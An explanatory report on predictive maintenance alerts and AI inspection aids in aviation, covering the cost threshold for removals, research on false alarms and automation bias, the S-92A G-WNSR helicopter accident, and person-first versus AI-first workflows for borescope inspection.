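An airline that receives an alert can remove the component or leave it in place. Let *p* be the chance that the component will fail, *F* the cost of removing a sound one, and *M* the cost of a failure that nobody prevented. Removing the component is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Leaving it in place has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Removal is cheaper when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

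*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a needless removal costs $10,000 and an unprevented failure costs $90,000, the airline should remove the component whenever its chance of failure is above 10%, or 10,000 ÷ (10,000 + 90,000), even if it is probably sound.

The example model's 8% precision falls just short of that. If the airline removed a valve after every alert, it would avoid 90 failures worth $8.1 million but spend almost $10 million on removing sound valves. At 47% precision, it would avoid the same failures and spend only about $1 million on removing sound valves.

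The 8% alerts can still be useful, because mechanics can often do something cheaper than remove the part. Suppose a $500 test at the aircraft reliably shows whether the valve is failing. The test is worthwhile whenever *p* × $90,000 exceeds $500, which means whenever *p* is above about 0.6%. Testing after all 1,089 alerts would cost about $545,000. An airline can therefore tolerate far more false alarms if each alert leads to a quick test than if it leads to a replacement.

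The limit applies to each alert separately. If an airline sets its threshold so that 10% of all alerts are correct, the strongest alerts could have a 40% chance of being correct and the weakest only 2%. Removing parts in response to the weakest alerts would lose money, even though the average looks acceptable.

The rule rests on several assumptions. It treats a justified removal as free because the airline would have had to replace the part anyway, so *M* includes only the extra cost of an unplanned failure. It also assumes that *p* is accurate. A model's score is often only a ranking, so someone has to check that about 10% of components scored at 10% actually fail. The rule further assumes that the airline can act in time and that the removal itself does no harm, although any removal can lead to a part being installed wrongly. It minimises average cost, which may not suit a small airline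 with one spare valve.

Parts whose failure could kill people need a different rule. There is no agreed value for *M*, and any very large figure pushes the probability limit close to zero. The decision would then depend on whether the model can tell a chance of one in 10,000 from one in a million, which nobody can verify when there have been few failures or none. Averaging costs would also let savings on valves offset a crash. These parts have fixed limits in the approved data, such as a number of flights or a crack length. A part comes off at its limit even if its score is low, unless the approved data allow a low score to extend the limit. A high score can justify removing it earlier.

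### What "no fault found" removals cost

When a part seems faulty on the aircraft but passes its workshop tests, the workshop records "no fault found". Aviation Week's *Tackling False-Positive Part Deviations* calls these cases a frustrating waste of money and effort, because the workshop must still vet the part. The airline also pays for the technician's time, shipping, and a spare to use while the part is away.

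*Assessing the Benefits of Advanced Analytics on Maintenance Processes and Costs* (Hall, 2019), a presentation by a Boeing data science director, compares these costs with the cost of unscheduled maintenance that a prediction could have avoided. Low precision leads to more "no fault found" removals, and low recall leads to more avoidable failures. Hall gives no dollar figures, and they would vary widely, since a needless removal costs little if the valve is easy to reach and the workshop is nearby.

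A "no fault found" result is weaker evidence of a false alarm than it appears. The fault may occur only when the part is cold or vibrating, but the workshop tests it warm and motionless on a bench. A real fault elsewhere may also have triggered the alert, such as a damaged connector next to a valve. In that case, the technician replaced a working valve and the fault is still on the aircraft.

### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

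Experiments suggest that people respond differently to the hundredth alert than to the first, but the cost rule assumes that their response stays the same. The researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting when an alert arrives, from reliance, which is not acting when there is no alert. (Reliance is narrower here than in "over-reliance", which covers both.) A technician complies by opening a panel after an alert, and relies on the system by leaving the panel closed because no alert has come. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance.

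Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. Three of the four groups had an aid that spoke a warning. After practice, the students completed 80 trials, half of them with a failure. One aid was always right. The other two were each right in 60% of trials, but one gave false alarms and the other missed failures.

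| Group | The aid's alerts and misses | Average time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | None | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect aid | 40 correct alerts | 0.42 seconds |
| Aid prone to false alarms | 40 correct alerts, 32 false alarms | 1.91 seconds |
| Aid prone to misses | 8 correct alerts, 32 misses | 0.88 seconds |

Students whose aid gave false alarms took more than twice as long as students with no aid, and detected failures less accurately. They agreed with 93% of the correct warnings, so they were not simply ignoring them. Dixon and colleagues infer that the students checked the gauge before responding to a warning. Even so, the students accepted 35% of the false alarms.

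The same students also lost confidence in the aid when it gave no warning. It never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until a warning came. But their joystick control suffered even before any warning, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Misses had a narrower effect. Students with the miss-prone aid watched the gauge more, but they responded to warnings as quickly as students with the perfect aid.

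One explanation is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, removed that difference by telling participants after every trial whether they had been right. The 60 students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, with a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat". They used the green cues when 95% of the red cues were correct, but gave them no weight when only 75% of the red cues were correct, although 90% of the green cues were correct in both cases. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no clear effect on how students responded to red. The paper suggests that people may fear missing a target more than raising a false alarm, so any sign that the cues are unreliable makes them check.

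The first study in a Flinders University thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, however, found no evidence that false alarms harmed performance more than misses did when people used a 95%-reliable aid for a simulated baggage screening task. Perhaps the aid made too few errors of either kind to annoy participants much.

Higher precision does not solve the problem, because people check more precise alerts less often. *Human operators' blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors* (Schuler and Yang, 2022) combined eight sources to measure how often people follow an aid without checking the underlying information. For every 10-percentage-point increase in precision, the share of alerts people followed without checking rose by about 8 percentage points. Skipping the check saves time, but when a usually reliable alert is wrong, the technician is less likely to find out before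 replacing the part.

The findings on reliance may not transfer well to aircraft maintenance. The students could glance at the gauge whenever they liked, so distrusting the aid's silence took only some attention. A technician can't monitor 2,000 valves, and nobody will open the panel without an alert or a scheduled task. Reliance in maintenance is therefore close to complete, whether or not technicians trust the software. The findings on compliance are likely to transfer better, because checking an alert takes a technician minutes or hours instead of a second. Students also learned immediately whether they had been right, whereas a technician may never find out.

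### The search for a minimum reliability

In a 2007 review of earlier experiments, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated that an aid must be 70% reliable before it helps at all, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. Below that level, people were more likely to do worse with the aid than without it. The figure is attractive because it looks like a standard that a buyer could put in a contract.

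Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis for the FAA in *Separation Management*, using stricter methods and 34 comparisons from 12 studies. They found a similar crossover of 65%, but with an interval from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies, both from the same research group, found that an aid made people perform worse. Without those two studies, one of which was the joystick experiment, there would be no crossover to calculate.

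A later experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, people with an alarm that was prone to misses and right only 68.75% of the time still did better on the monitoring task than people with no alarm. But they had to pay more attention, and their performance on another task declined.

The 70% figure has a worse problem for maintenance. "Reliability" here means accuracy, which includes the cases where the software correctly gives no alert, so it is no use when faults are rare. The example model with 8% precision is 99% reliable by this measure. Rein and colleagues found the same problem with software that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. The software passed comfortably when they counted correct non-alerts generously, and failed when they left them out. An airline should not use 70% as a standard for failure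 predictions.

A minimum precision would be more useful, but Rein and colleagues found no consistent relationship between precision and benefit. In one study they included, an aid with 23% precision greatly improved students' performance in a visual search. The false-alarm-prone aid in the joystick experiment had 56% precision and made students perform much worse. The searchers had only one task, while the joystick users had two, which may explain some of the difference. If so, an engineer whose only job is to review alerts can cope with lower precision than a technician who has three aircraft to turn around.

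### How Boeing and airlines judge alerts

There is no industry standard for managing an alert from its creation to its retirement, and Boeing notes that the parties involved may want different things from it. Boeing's catalogue contains thousands of alerts. Sindewald and colleagues recommend setting a minimum performance for each alert, based on costs, before the data scientists start work. A beta test then runs the alert on live data. This can expose confirmation bias, since a model fitted to past failures may look better than it is. The test also shows whether the people who receive the alert can use it.

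After release, Boeing runs a "burn-in" period in which it compares the number of alerts per flight with the number it expected. Formal scoring begins later, starting with how customers respond to the alerts. Boeing considers an alert good if customers accept it most of the time and complete the work, and poor if they mostly reject it or let it expire. Analysts then look for causes that would make the rating unfair, such as a shortage of parts, and calculate precision and recall only for the worst-performing alerts. Boeing says it has used customer response data to reduce clutter, change how often alerts appear and adjust them to airlines' preferences.

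The method is practical, because working out precision for thousands of alerts would require removal and logbook records that Boeing often lacks. But acceptance measures compliance, and people can comply with a wrong alert. If technicians replace a valve every time and nobody examines the old ones, the alert will score well however many of those valves were sound. Acceptance also doesn't capture failures the system missed, since nobody can accept or reject an alert that was never issued. The method will therefore find alerts that people ignore but not those they follow too readily. A remedy that would take little work is to calculate precision for a random sample of alerts with high acceptance rates as well.

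Sindewald and colleagues also recommend retiring obsolete alerts, and warn that keeping them leads to fatigue and distrust. Models that learn from data need particular attention because their accuracy drifts over time. In October 2026, Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* reported that repair shops were adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk.

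### What an alert screen should show

The person reviewing an alert needs enough information to decide whether to test the part, replace it or wait. A hypothetical screen for the valve could contain the following.

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The valve has closed more slowly on each of the last six flights. A graph shows every flight since someone last replaced it. |
| Time left | Half of the valves with this pattern failed within 12 flights. The latest data are two days old. |
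| Possible action | Test the valve at tonight's stop, which takes 40 minutes, and replace it if it fails. A link opens the test in the manual. |
| Past accuracy | Of the last 40 alerts of this kind, technicians confirmed 19, found nothing in 14 and recorded no result for 7. Two valves failed without an alert. |

The graph lets an experienced reviewer notice what the model may have missed. The age of the data matters because a two-day delay can use up much of the warning. If this aircraft makes five flights a day, it may already have made ten of the 12 flights in that time. Hall calls the ability to act "key" for the same reason. A prediction has little value if the aircraft cannot reach a spare valve in time.

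Figures for past accuracy should account for alerts with no recorded result. Precision was 48% if all seven of these alerts were false and 65% if all seven were correct. A screen that left them out would show 58% and hide the uncertainty. The two failures without an alert show the reviewer that equipment can fail when the software gives no warning. The software can also display the model's confidence in the current alert, but only the record of past alerts shows what technicians found.

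Sindewald and colleagues observe that the same alert can be valuable to a predictive maintenance engineer but of little value to a maintenance controller. A controller with a departure in 20 minutes might first see the action and the time left, with the graph one tap away.

### Getting technicians' findings back to the model

The record of past accuracy exists only if technicians' findings reach the people who maintain the model. The work order should therefore include the alert's number, and the technician should be able to close the order as "fault confirmed", "different fault found", "nothing found", or "not checked". If the technician removes the part, its serial number can link the alert to the workshop's report. For the 737 MAX valve, that report could show whether the alert was correct, because a torn seal is visible once someone takes the actuator apart.

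Different companies often hold these records. The airline has the logbook, the repair shop or supplier has the workshop report, and the manufacturer may have the model. Darren Macer, a senior technical fellow at Boeing, says that growing attention to prediction accuracy is changing how these companies share such data. In one case, an airline that operates the Boeing 787 found the pattern that precedes mechanical wear in a compressor, and Boeing helped validate it and turned it into an alert for other airlines.

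These records must not list a part as failed just because it was replaced. Otherwise every false alarm that leads to a replacement enters the data as a confirmed failure, and the next version of the model learns to repeat it. Successful predictions also make the data harder to interpret, because a valve removed early can't go on to fail in service. Analysts can learn from its condition in the workshop, and from valves that stayed on the aircraft after someone rejected an alert. To find failures the model missed, they have to search the logbook for those with no earlier alert.

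The workshop's result should also go to the technician who replaced the valve. It may arrive weeks later, but it is often the technician's only way to learn whether the alert was right.

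## A helicopter accident in which the software had detected the fault

On 28 December 2016 a Sikorsky S-92A helicopter, registered G-WNSR, was about four feet above the deck of the West Franklin gas platform in the North Sea when it began turning right on its own. Full left pedal did not stop the turn. The pilots put the helicopter down hard, and it came to rest near the edge of the deck after turning through 187 degrees. None of the eleven people aboard was injured. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) concluded in its *Report on the accident to Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR* (2018) that if the pilots had lost control earlier, the helicopter would most likely have gone into the sea.

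A failing bearing caused the accident. A monitoring system had recorded the damage the day before, and two technicians had looked at the graph that evening.

### How HUMS monitors a bearing

Helicopters depend on rotors, shafts and gearboxes, and some of these parts have no backup. Since 1999 the UK has required vibration monitoring on passenger helicopters with more than nine seats. On the S-92A, this monitoring is part of the health and usage monitoring system (HUMS). Sensors record vibration in flight, a data card stores the readings, and a technician later loads them into a computer called the ground station.

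The failed bearing connects a non-rotating hydraulic piston to a rotating shaft. The piston moves the shaft to change the angle of the tail rotor blades, which controls how hard the tail rotor pushes against the helicopter's tendency to spin. As the bearing broke up, it twisted the piston until the piston snapped, and the blades then moved unpredictably. The AAIB could not establish why the bearing failed, because the damage had destroyed the evidence.

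To monitor this bearing, the software measures the energy of the gearbox's vibration between 15 and 20 kHz and divides it by the helicopter's own average. A healthy gearbox scores about 1, and the limit was 1.75. The average differs between helicopters, but engineers chose a fixed limit, so this was not machine learning.

The system sampled this gearbox only in steady cruising flight, for ten seconds about every eight minutes, so it measured the bearing for about 2% of the cruise.

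### From the first warning to the accident

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 December, after 6.9 hours of running | HUMS records the first reading above the limit |
| 27 December, last hour of flying | Readings rise to just over 17 |
| 27 December, evening | A technician downloads the data in Aberdeen and examines the graph with a colleague |
| 27 December, about 23:45 | The technician starts the final paperwork and then releases the helicopter to service |
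| 28 December, 07:22 | The helicopter leaves for the Elgin platform; the last nine of 12 readings on the way exceed the limit |
| 28 December, 08:42 | It swings 45 degrees to the right while lifting off from Elgin, and the pilots blame the wind |
| 28 December, 08:48 | The pilots lose control of its direction while landing at West Franklin |
| 28 December, 13:11 | The operator's HUMS specialists in Norway contact Aberdeen about the previous day's readings |

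The technician had started his shift on another helicopter. At about 17:00 the police called him about an attempted break-in at his garage, and he went home to meet them. The police later said he had seemed upset. When he returned an hour later, his supervisor gave him G-WNSR's routine maintenance and HUMS review. He always did the review first, in case the data called for extra work.

The technician began with the ground station's main program, which showed every component in green but did not include the bearing measurement. The program dated from 2001 and could not accommodate the bearing tool that Sikorsky introduced in 2007, so the tool ran separately. It drew a graph with a red line at the limit but gave no alert when a reading crossed the line. The operator's written flowchart for HUMS reviews omitted the tool, but the technician opened it anyway, as he had been trained to do.

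The graph looked odd because the red limit line, usually near the top, was near the bottom. Both axes adjusted automatically to fit the data, and a reading of 17 had stretched the vertical axis until the limit was only about a tenth of the way up. The horizontal axis covered the 82 days since the last gearbox maintenance, so the hour with the two highest readings took up about 0.05% of its width. On a graph 1,000 pixels wide, that is half a pixel, right at the edge.

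The technician had never seen a reading above the limit, but he knew that the axes rescaled and suspected that he was looking at one. He asked a colleague, and they tried several times to zoom in. When nothing happened, they decided that the strange scale could be a software glitch. The technician was still uneasy and made a mental note to tell his supervisor before signing the release. He spent the rest of the evening on maintenance, and when he came back to do the paperwork, he forgot to tell the supervisor.

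### Why nobody recognised the warning

The AAIB named human limits and the ground station's interface together as a contributory factor, and the two are hard to separate. A computer can easily tell that 17 is more than 1.75, but the tool left the technician to make this comparison by eye. When the graph was unclear, the helicopter's safety depended on him remembering to have a conversation he had planned for hours later.

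Psychologists call this prospective memory, and it fails easily when something else takes a person's attention. The AAIB suggested that the technician lost the thought while concentrating on safety-critical checks, and that the prospect of going home may then have reminded him of the break-in. No work remained for the night shift, so he had no handover conversation to prompt him. He had asked a colleague, but both men took the failed zoom to mean there was no peak.

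An anomaly in the software probably explains the failed zoom. In the main program, users could zoom in by dragging a box across the graph either down and to the right or up and to the right. In the bearing tool, only dragging down and to the right worked. Dragging upwards zoomed out, which did nothing if the whole graph was already showing. Neither the user guide nor the training mentioned the difference.

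The guide recommended dragging down and to the right, which worked in both programs, but technicians did not always do this. The AAIB listed this too as contributing to the accident. It would be unfair to treat it as simple carelessness, because the other method gave the right result in the program that technicians opened first, so they had no reason to think the direction mattered.

### Was the real problem a lack of time?

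Even a perfect screen cannot help if the bearing fails before anyone downloads the data. G-WNSR's bearing failed about four flying hours after the first reading above the limit. In two earlier accidents to another helicopter type, the EC225, the warning time was also under five hours. UK guidance allowed up to 25 flying hours between downloads, or ten for components that needed close monitoring. G-WNSR's operator was stricter, requiring a download at every return to a main base and at least every five flying hours.

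The chance of catching the fault in time can be roughly estimated as the warning time divided by the interval between downloads, up to a maximum of 100%. This assumes that downloads are evenly spaced, that the first warning is equally likely at any point between them, and that someone always recognises it in the downloaded data.

| Flying hours between downloads | Chance with 4 hours' warning | Chance with 16 hours' warning |
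|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16% | 64% |
| 10 | 40% | 100% |
| 5 | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

Even with a perfect screen, technicians who checked the data at the longest interval in the guidance would catch a failure that develops over four hours only about one time in six. The AAIB also found the permitted intervals ineffective for detecting imminent failures. The argument about time is therefore a valid criticism of the monitoring system in general.

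It does not explain this accident, however. The helicopter happened to return to base in time and spent the night in a hangar, with the evidence already on the ground station. The AAIB concluded that the operator would have replaced the bearing before the next flight if anyone had detected the reading. The specialists in Norway found it, but they reviewed each day's data the following day. They were available at any hour, and the technicians were supposed to contact them about any alert, but the bearing tool never produced one.

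### What changed afterwards

Sikorsky had already released a better program in May 2015. Its opening page listed every reading above a limit, including those from the bearing tool. G-WNSR's operator was still trialling it, because Sikorsky did not issue the necessary changes to the maintenance manual until March 2017.

In the new program, Sikorsky had raised the limit for this bearing from 1.75 to 2.5 to reduce false alarms. A reading of 17 would still have triggered an alert, but after the accident Sikorsky went back to 1.75. Until the next version came out, the program did not flag readings between the two limits, and the manual included a warning that technicians should look for them themselves.

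In January 2017 Sikorsky told operators to review the bearing data every three flying hours, or every six with the latest version of the new program. The FAA ordered operators to inspect every such bearing before further flight, then check it with a borescope (a small camera on a probe) every ten hours. Its order did not require them to review HUMS data.

By April 2017, operators had removed 19 of the shafts that hold these bearings, from a fleet of about 275 helicopters. The AAIB lists ten as removed because of HUMS readings above 1.75. Only one of the 19 bearings showed unusual wear, so at most one of the ten HUMS removals uncovered a problem, which is a precision of 10% at best. That would be poor for a cooling valve, but it is easier to justify for a part whose failure can bring down a helicopter.

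The operator corrected its flowchart and now requires a second licensed technician to make an additional check before release. This will work best if the second technician examines the data before hearing the first one's explanation, because two technicians had already convinced each other of a wrong explanation.

The industry association HeliOffshore gives similar advice in *Health & Usage Monitoring Systems*. It recommends a download at every return to the main base and a second review every day. The ideal system it describes shows every reading over a limit on one page and avoids separate add-on programs wherever possible.

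### The dispute over warning the pilots

The AAIB also made two recommendations to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and gives their status in *Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR* (2026). In one, it called for research into taking vibration readings more often. EASA planned such research in 2020 but decided against it in 2025, saying that modern systems can complete a set of readings within minutes and that the main obstacle to more frequent readings is that they require steady flight. The AAIB accepted this answer.

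The other recommendation was to analyse the data in near real time and tell the pilots about any reading over a limit, at least before take-off and after landing. EASA's rules of December 2024 allow cockpit warnings but do not require them. EASA argued that it is very difficult to make the monitoring reliable enough for in-flight warnings that demand immediate action. EASA and the manufacturers in its working group considered a requirement unjustified and potentially counterproductive. The AAIB had deliberately asked only for warnings on the ground, so it rated the response "Not Adequate". EASA plans no further action, and both recommendations are closed.

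The facts of this accident support the AAIB's view. G-WNSR stood on the Elgin platform for 22 minutes with nine new readings over the limit in its memory, and a message during that time could have kept it there. But if most warnings were false alarms, as the bearing removals suggest they might be, frequent warnings would strand helicopters on platforms far from a maintenance base.

### What carries over to AI tools

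More sophisticated software can give earlier warnings. When Sikorsky re-analysed G-WNSR's data, changing the limit made no difference, but using other vibration measurements and new algorithms extended the warning from four flying hours to just over 16. The engineers already knew which bearing had failed and when, so the improvement is less certain than it sounds. The AAIB gives no false alarm rate for the new method.

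A related approach, advanced anomaly detection, is closer to machine learning. It compares many measurements at once with a statistical model of normal behaviour built from data on the whole fleet. It can detect an unusual combination even when every measurement is within its own limit. But a 2012 study for the UK Civil Aviation Authority, cited by the AAIB, found that for tail rotors even this method was unlikely to give a warning much earlier than the end of the last flight before the failure.

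HeliOffshore recommends that specialists review anomaly detection results at least weekly and act promptly on automatic alerts. A helicopter that flies ten hours a day would use up a 16-hour warning in less than two days, so only acting on the automatic alerts could prevent a failure like this one.

None of this would have helped on the evening of 27 December, because the software had already detected the fault. If an AI model had shown its results on the same graph, the technicians would have had the same problem. Airlines that add AI tools to older software also risk repeating the situation in Aberdeen, where one program showed green while the warning was in another, and a habit from using the first program did not work in the second.

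The technicians under-relied on the software when they dismissed a correct result as a possible glitch. AI could make this mistake more common because its output is often harder to explain. The limit in this case was fixed, so a working zoom would have settled the question in seconds. A technician who doubts an AI system's score needs to see the readings behind it and have somewhere to record the doubt. If the ground station had let the technician mark the graph as unexplained, and had blocked the release until someone resolved it, he would not have had to rely on his memory.

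AI tools also need a rule for missing data. HUMS took no readings of the bearing during the swing at Elgin or the five-minute flight that followed, because the helicopter was not in a steady cruise. For this bearing, HeliOffshore advises against a passenger flight if the time since the last reading, plus the length of the flight, would exceed the maximum review interval. An airline could apply the same rule to failure predictions, so that nobody treats the lack of an alert as a sign that a part is healthy when the software has no recent data.

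## AI that marks damage in inspection images

More than 80% of inspections on large airliners are visual, according to the FAA's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996). Inspectors look over the metal with a torch or study pictures from a camera inside an engine. How much AI software helps by marking damage in these pictures depends on why inspectors miss it. Marking a dent helps an inspector who overlooked it more than one who saw it and judged it harmless.

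### Searching and deciding

*Good Practices in Visual Inspection* (Drury and Watson, 2002) divides visual inspection into five functions: initiate, access, search, decision and response. An inspector, a technician who specialises in finding defects, prepares for the task, gets to the area, searches it, decides whether anything there is a defect, and reports any defects.

During a search, the eyes rest on one spot, take in a small area around it and jump to the next. An inspector can miss a crack because the eyes never stopped close enough to it. This is more likely in poor light or when the inspector has a large area to cover in a short time. The decision begins once something looks odd. The inspector has to tell a crack from a scratch, or a dent from a lump of dirt, and then judge whether the damage is within limits. Inspectors get this wrong when they do not know the limits or when damage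 looks different from what they expect.

A box drawn around a dent can help an inspector who has overlooked it (a search failure). If the inspector sees the dent but misjudges whether it is acceptable (a decision failure), a measurement or a photograph of an unacceptable dent would help more.

### How much inspectors find without AI

In the benchmark study, twelve experienced inspectors from four US airlines each spent two days inspecting an out-of-service Boeing 737 and a set of test panels. The panels contained 117 cracks growing from rivets. Each inspector found between 22 and 77 of them and raised between 2 and 40 false alarms. Inspectors who raised more false alarms did not necessarily find more cracks. One found 73 cracks with 40 false alarms, and another found 69 with 2.

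The researchers then used video to separate search from decision. They counted a search as successful if the inspector paused at a rivet and moved the torch or his head for another look. Eleven inspectors had usable video, and their searches succeeded at only 44% to 69% of the cracked rivets. Decisions varied more. Two inspectors made no mistakes once they had stopped at a rivet, while another dismissed more than half of the cracks he examined.

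The inspector who found the fewest cracks in the panels found 34 of the 64 listed flaws on the aircraft, as many as anyone, while the inspector who found the most cracks in the panels found only 10 flaws on the aircraft, the fewest. The FAA concluded that performance depends on the task. Wenner and Spencer (2003), in *The impact of instructions on aircraft visual inspection performance*, also saw wide variation among 42 inspectors on a Boeing 737. An airline should therefore be wary of judging a person or a program by one test on one kind of damage.

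Many of the benchmark cracks were shorter than the length that manufacturers and airlines treat as detectable when they set inspection intervals, so the misses do not show that inspections leave aircraft unsafe.

Obvious damage can distract inspectors from other damage nearby. All twelve inspectors reported a frame that had broken in two, but only three reported a clear crack about five inches away. Some may have overlooked it, though at least one saw no point in looking further because the whole frame needed repair anyway. Another inspector fetched a magnifying glass to find a crack that he knew had to be there, and missed a 1.5-inch crack three inches above it.

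Inspecting engine blades differs because each picture covers a small area. Aust, Pons and Mitrovic (2021), in *Evaluation of Influence Factors on the Visual Inspection Performance*, showed 137 images to 50 inspectors, engineers and assembly workers at an engine repair shop. The participants judged 82.6% of blades correctly in photographs of single blades, but only 63.8% in borescope pictures. They found every nick but only 11% of cracks. One cracked blade also had a burn, and eye tracking showed that a participant who missed the crack had stopped searching after finding the burn.

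Eye tracking also showed why 19 of the 50 people missed one dent. Four never looked at it, eight glanced at it without recognising it, and seven looked at it for some time and decided it was acceptable. A mark might have helped the twelve who didn't notice the dent, but the other seven had already found it.

The participants also often reported damage on undamaged blades. In one part of the study, they judged at most 48% of these blades correctly, depending on the background colour. Aust and colleagues suggest that people were more likely to report damage because the test contained a high share of damaged blades and because they knew researchers were recording them. Real inspections contain far fewer defects, so inspectors at work may raise fewer false alarms but miss more defects.

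### From the camera to a decision about the blade

In a borescope inspection, an inspector feeds the camera into the engine through a small opening and turns the engine so that the blades pass in front of it. GE Aerospace describes templates that display overlays and example images on the borescope screen, so that different people capture the same view. The view they capture limits every later step of the inspection. When Aust and colleagues photographed blades from eight angles, people judged 87.5% correctly from the best angle and 51% from the worst.

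The software then looks for damage. An older image-processing program converts the picture to greyscale, traces the blade's outline and compares it with that of an undamaged blade. It draws a box around any difference. An AI model learns what damage looks like from thousands of pictures that people have labelled. In either case, someone has to choose how readily the software marks an area. As in failure prediction, a more sensitive setting misses less damage but raises more false alarms.

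A technician reviews each box, dismisses dirt and reflections, and identifies and measures the damage. The last step is disposition, the decision about what happens to the part. Aust, Shankland and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Defect Detection and Decision-Support in Gas Turbine Blade Inspection*, use two limits, an acceptable size *a* and a larger reject size *r*. For a defect of size *d*:

- If *d* ≤ *a*, the blade is airworthy as it is.
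- If *a* < *d* ≤ *r*, the shop can repair the blade.
- If *d* > *r*, the shop must scrap it.

Checking damage against a limit is easy to automate, but the check needs the right type of damage as well as the right size, because different types can have different limits. In the eye-tracking study, people named the type correctly for only 62.3% of the defects they found, and they called 45.7% of edge dents nicks. A technician can therefore accept a correct mark, misidentify the type of damage and send the blade to the wrong place. A useful screen would show the measurement, the limit for that type of damage and a picture of each type it might be.

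### People against software in 2022

*Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies in the Visual Inspection* (Aust and Pons, 2022) compared the 50 participants' results with those of three machines.

| Task | People: correct | Machine: correct | Time per blade: people, machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 photographs of single blades | 76.2% | 48.8% (image processing) | 15 s, 0.2 s |
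| 20 borescope pictures | 63.8% | 47.4% (AI) | 21 s, 0.025 s |
| 26 blades that people could touch | 84.0% | 100% (3D scanner) | 22 s, 55 s |

The image-processing program detected 42.2% of defects and wrongly marked 27.8% of sound blades. Those figures fit its overall score only if almost four in five blades in the set were damaged. If only 100 blades in 10,000 were damaged, the program would find 42 of them and wrongly mark about 2,750 sound blades, so fewer than 2% of its marks would be correct.

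The AI was a commercial prototype. Its false alarm rate was half that of people, but it found no bends, sometimes marked harmless deposits, and performed poorly on badly lit blades. There were so few borescope pictures that one more correct answer would have raised its score by about five percentage points. The test also used still pictures, whereas in practice the software would process video with 30 to 60 frames of each blade, giving it many more chances to detect damage.

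These scores are out of date because AI has advanced a great deal since. The 3D scanner's result is also less useful than it looks, because the scanner needs the blade on a bench and so cannot replace a borescope inspection. The finding about consistency probably still applies. All three machines gave the same result when they inspected the same blade twice, while people agreed with their own earlier answer 82.5% of the time. Consistency makes software easier to test, but a program that misses a certain kind of bend will miss it on every engine until someone changes the program.

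### Why a second check may add little

Airlines could use the software as a second check on the inspector. If each check misses 10% of defects, it is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that together they miss only 1%. Statistical Engineering's *Repeated Inspections* points out that this works only if the checks are independent. The general rule is:

chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses what the first missed

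Take 1,000 defects, of which each check misses 100.

| How the errors are related | Defects that both checks miss |
|---|---|
| Independent: the second check misses 10% of what the first missed | 10 (1%) |
| Some defects are harder for both: it misses 32.5% | about 33 (3%) |
| Identical: it misses everything the first missed | 100 (10%) |

The middle row assumes that 800 of the defects are easy to find and 200 are hard. Each check misses 2.5% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, so it still misses 100 in total. If neither check influences the other, both miss the same 32.5 defects on average, of which 32 are hard. That is about three times the 10 expected from multiplying the two overall miss rates.

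Repeated inspections fail to improve detection only in the last row, but Statistical Engineering goes further and says that they do not improve it at all. *The Two-Inspector Problem* (1986) modelled ways of combining two inspectors and concluded that two are better than one, and that the way of combining them changed performance by only 5% to 10%. But it also describes a "fault rate effect", in which people detect a smaller share of defects at each reinspection. *Pairing human and machine vision in industrial inspection tasks* (1993) raises the same problem for a person and a machine working together.

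A person and an AI model that study the same picture probably fall near the middle row. In the 2022 comparison, people and software both had trouble with small nicks and dents that barely stood out from the metal. They also differed in useful ways, since the image-processing program found every curled blade tip while people missed 11%. A second picture from another angle, or a 3D scan, should make the checks more independent than another look at the same picture.

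Some aerospace companies have several inspectors examine the same items in parallel, according to *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors* (Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini, 2025). If the inspectors talked to each other first, their checks would be less independent, as with the two technicians who looked at G-WNSR's graph.

### Who should look first

In an AI-first workflow, the software searches the images and an inspector checks its marks. This takes the least inspector time and is good at removing false alarms. But an inspector who looks only at the marks will not find damage that the software missed. Because of automation bias, inspectors are unlikely to search the rest of the image as carefully as they would without the software.

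*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a trial of an AI inspection cell, with a camera on a robot arm, at a kitchen appliance factory. Eye tracking showed that operators using the cell looked at the component 82% fewer times during inspection. The paper treats this as a sign of less visual workload, which is a benefit if the cell finds the defects. But operators also have far fewer chances to notice a defect that the cell misses.

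This order works least well for rare defects. Tait and Harding (2016), in *Design of an aid to visual inspection workstation*, noted that some critical defects appear only once or twice a year, and that the most sophisticated image programs of the time could not recognise everything. A model that needs thousands of examples will have few or none of these defects to learn from. The fault rate effect adds to the problem, because once the software has marked the common damage, the defects left for the person to find are even rarer.

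**Person first.** The person searches the whole picture and records any damage before the software shows its marks. The person therefore searches fully for unusual defects, and the two checks are as independent as they can be when both use the same picture. This takes longer than inspection without AI. People may also search less carefully once they know that the software will check after them, and someone who has just declared a blade undamaged may be reluctant to accept a mark on it. Aust and Pons propose having the person and the software inspect separately and an expert settle any disagreement, which would help with this reluctance.

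With **both at once**, the marks appear while the person is searching. This is likely to be quicker than having the person search first, and the person can still notice unmarked damage. But the marks will attract attention, much as the broken frame did in the benchmark study and the burn did on the cracked blade. Neither case involved AI, so they only suggest what marks might do. The checks are also less independent, because the person sees the software's marks before forming a judgment.

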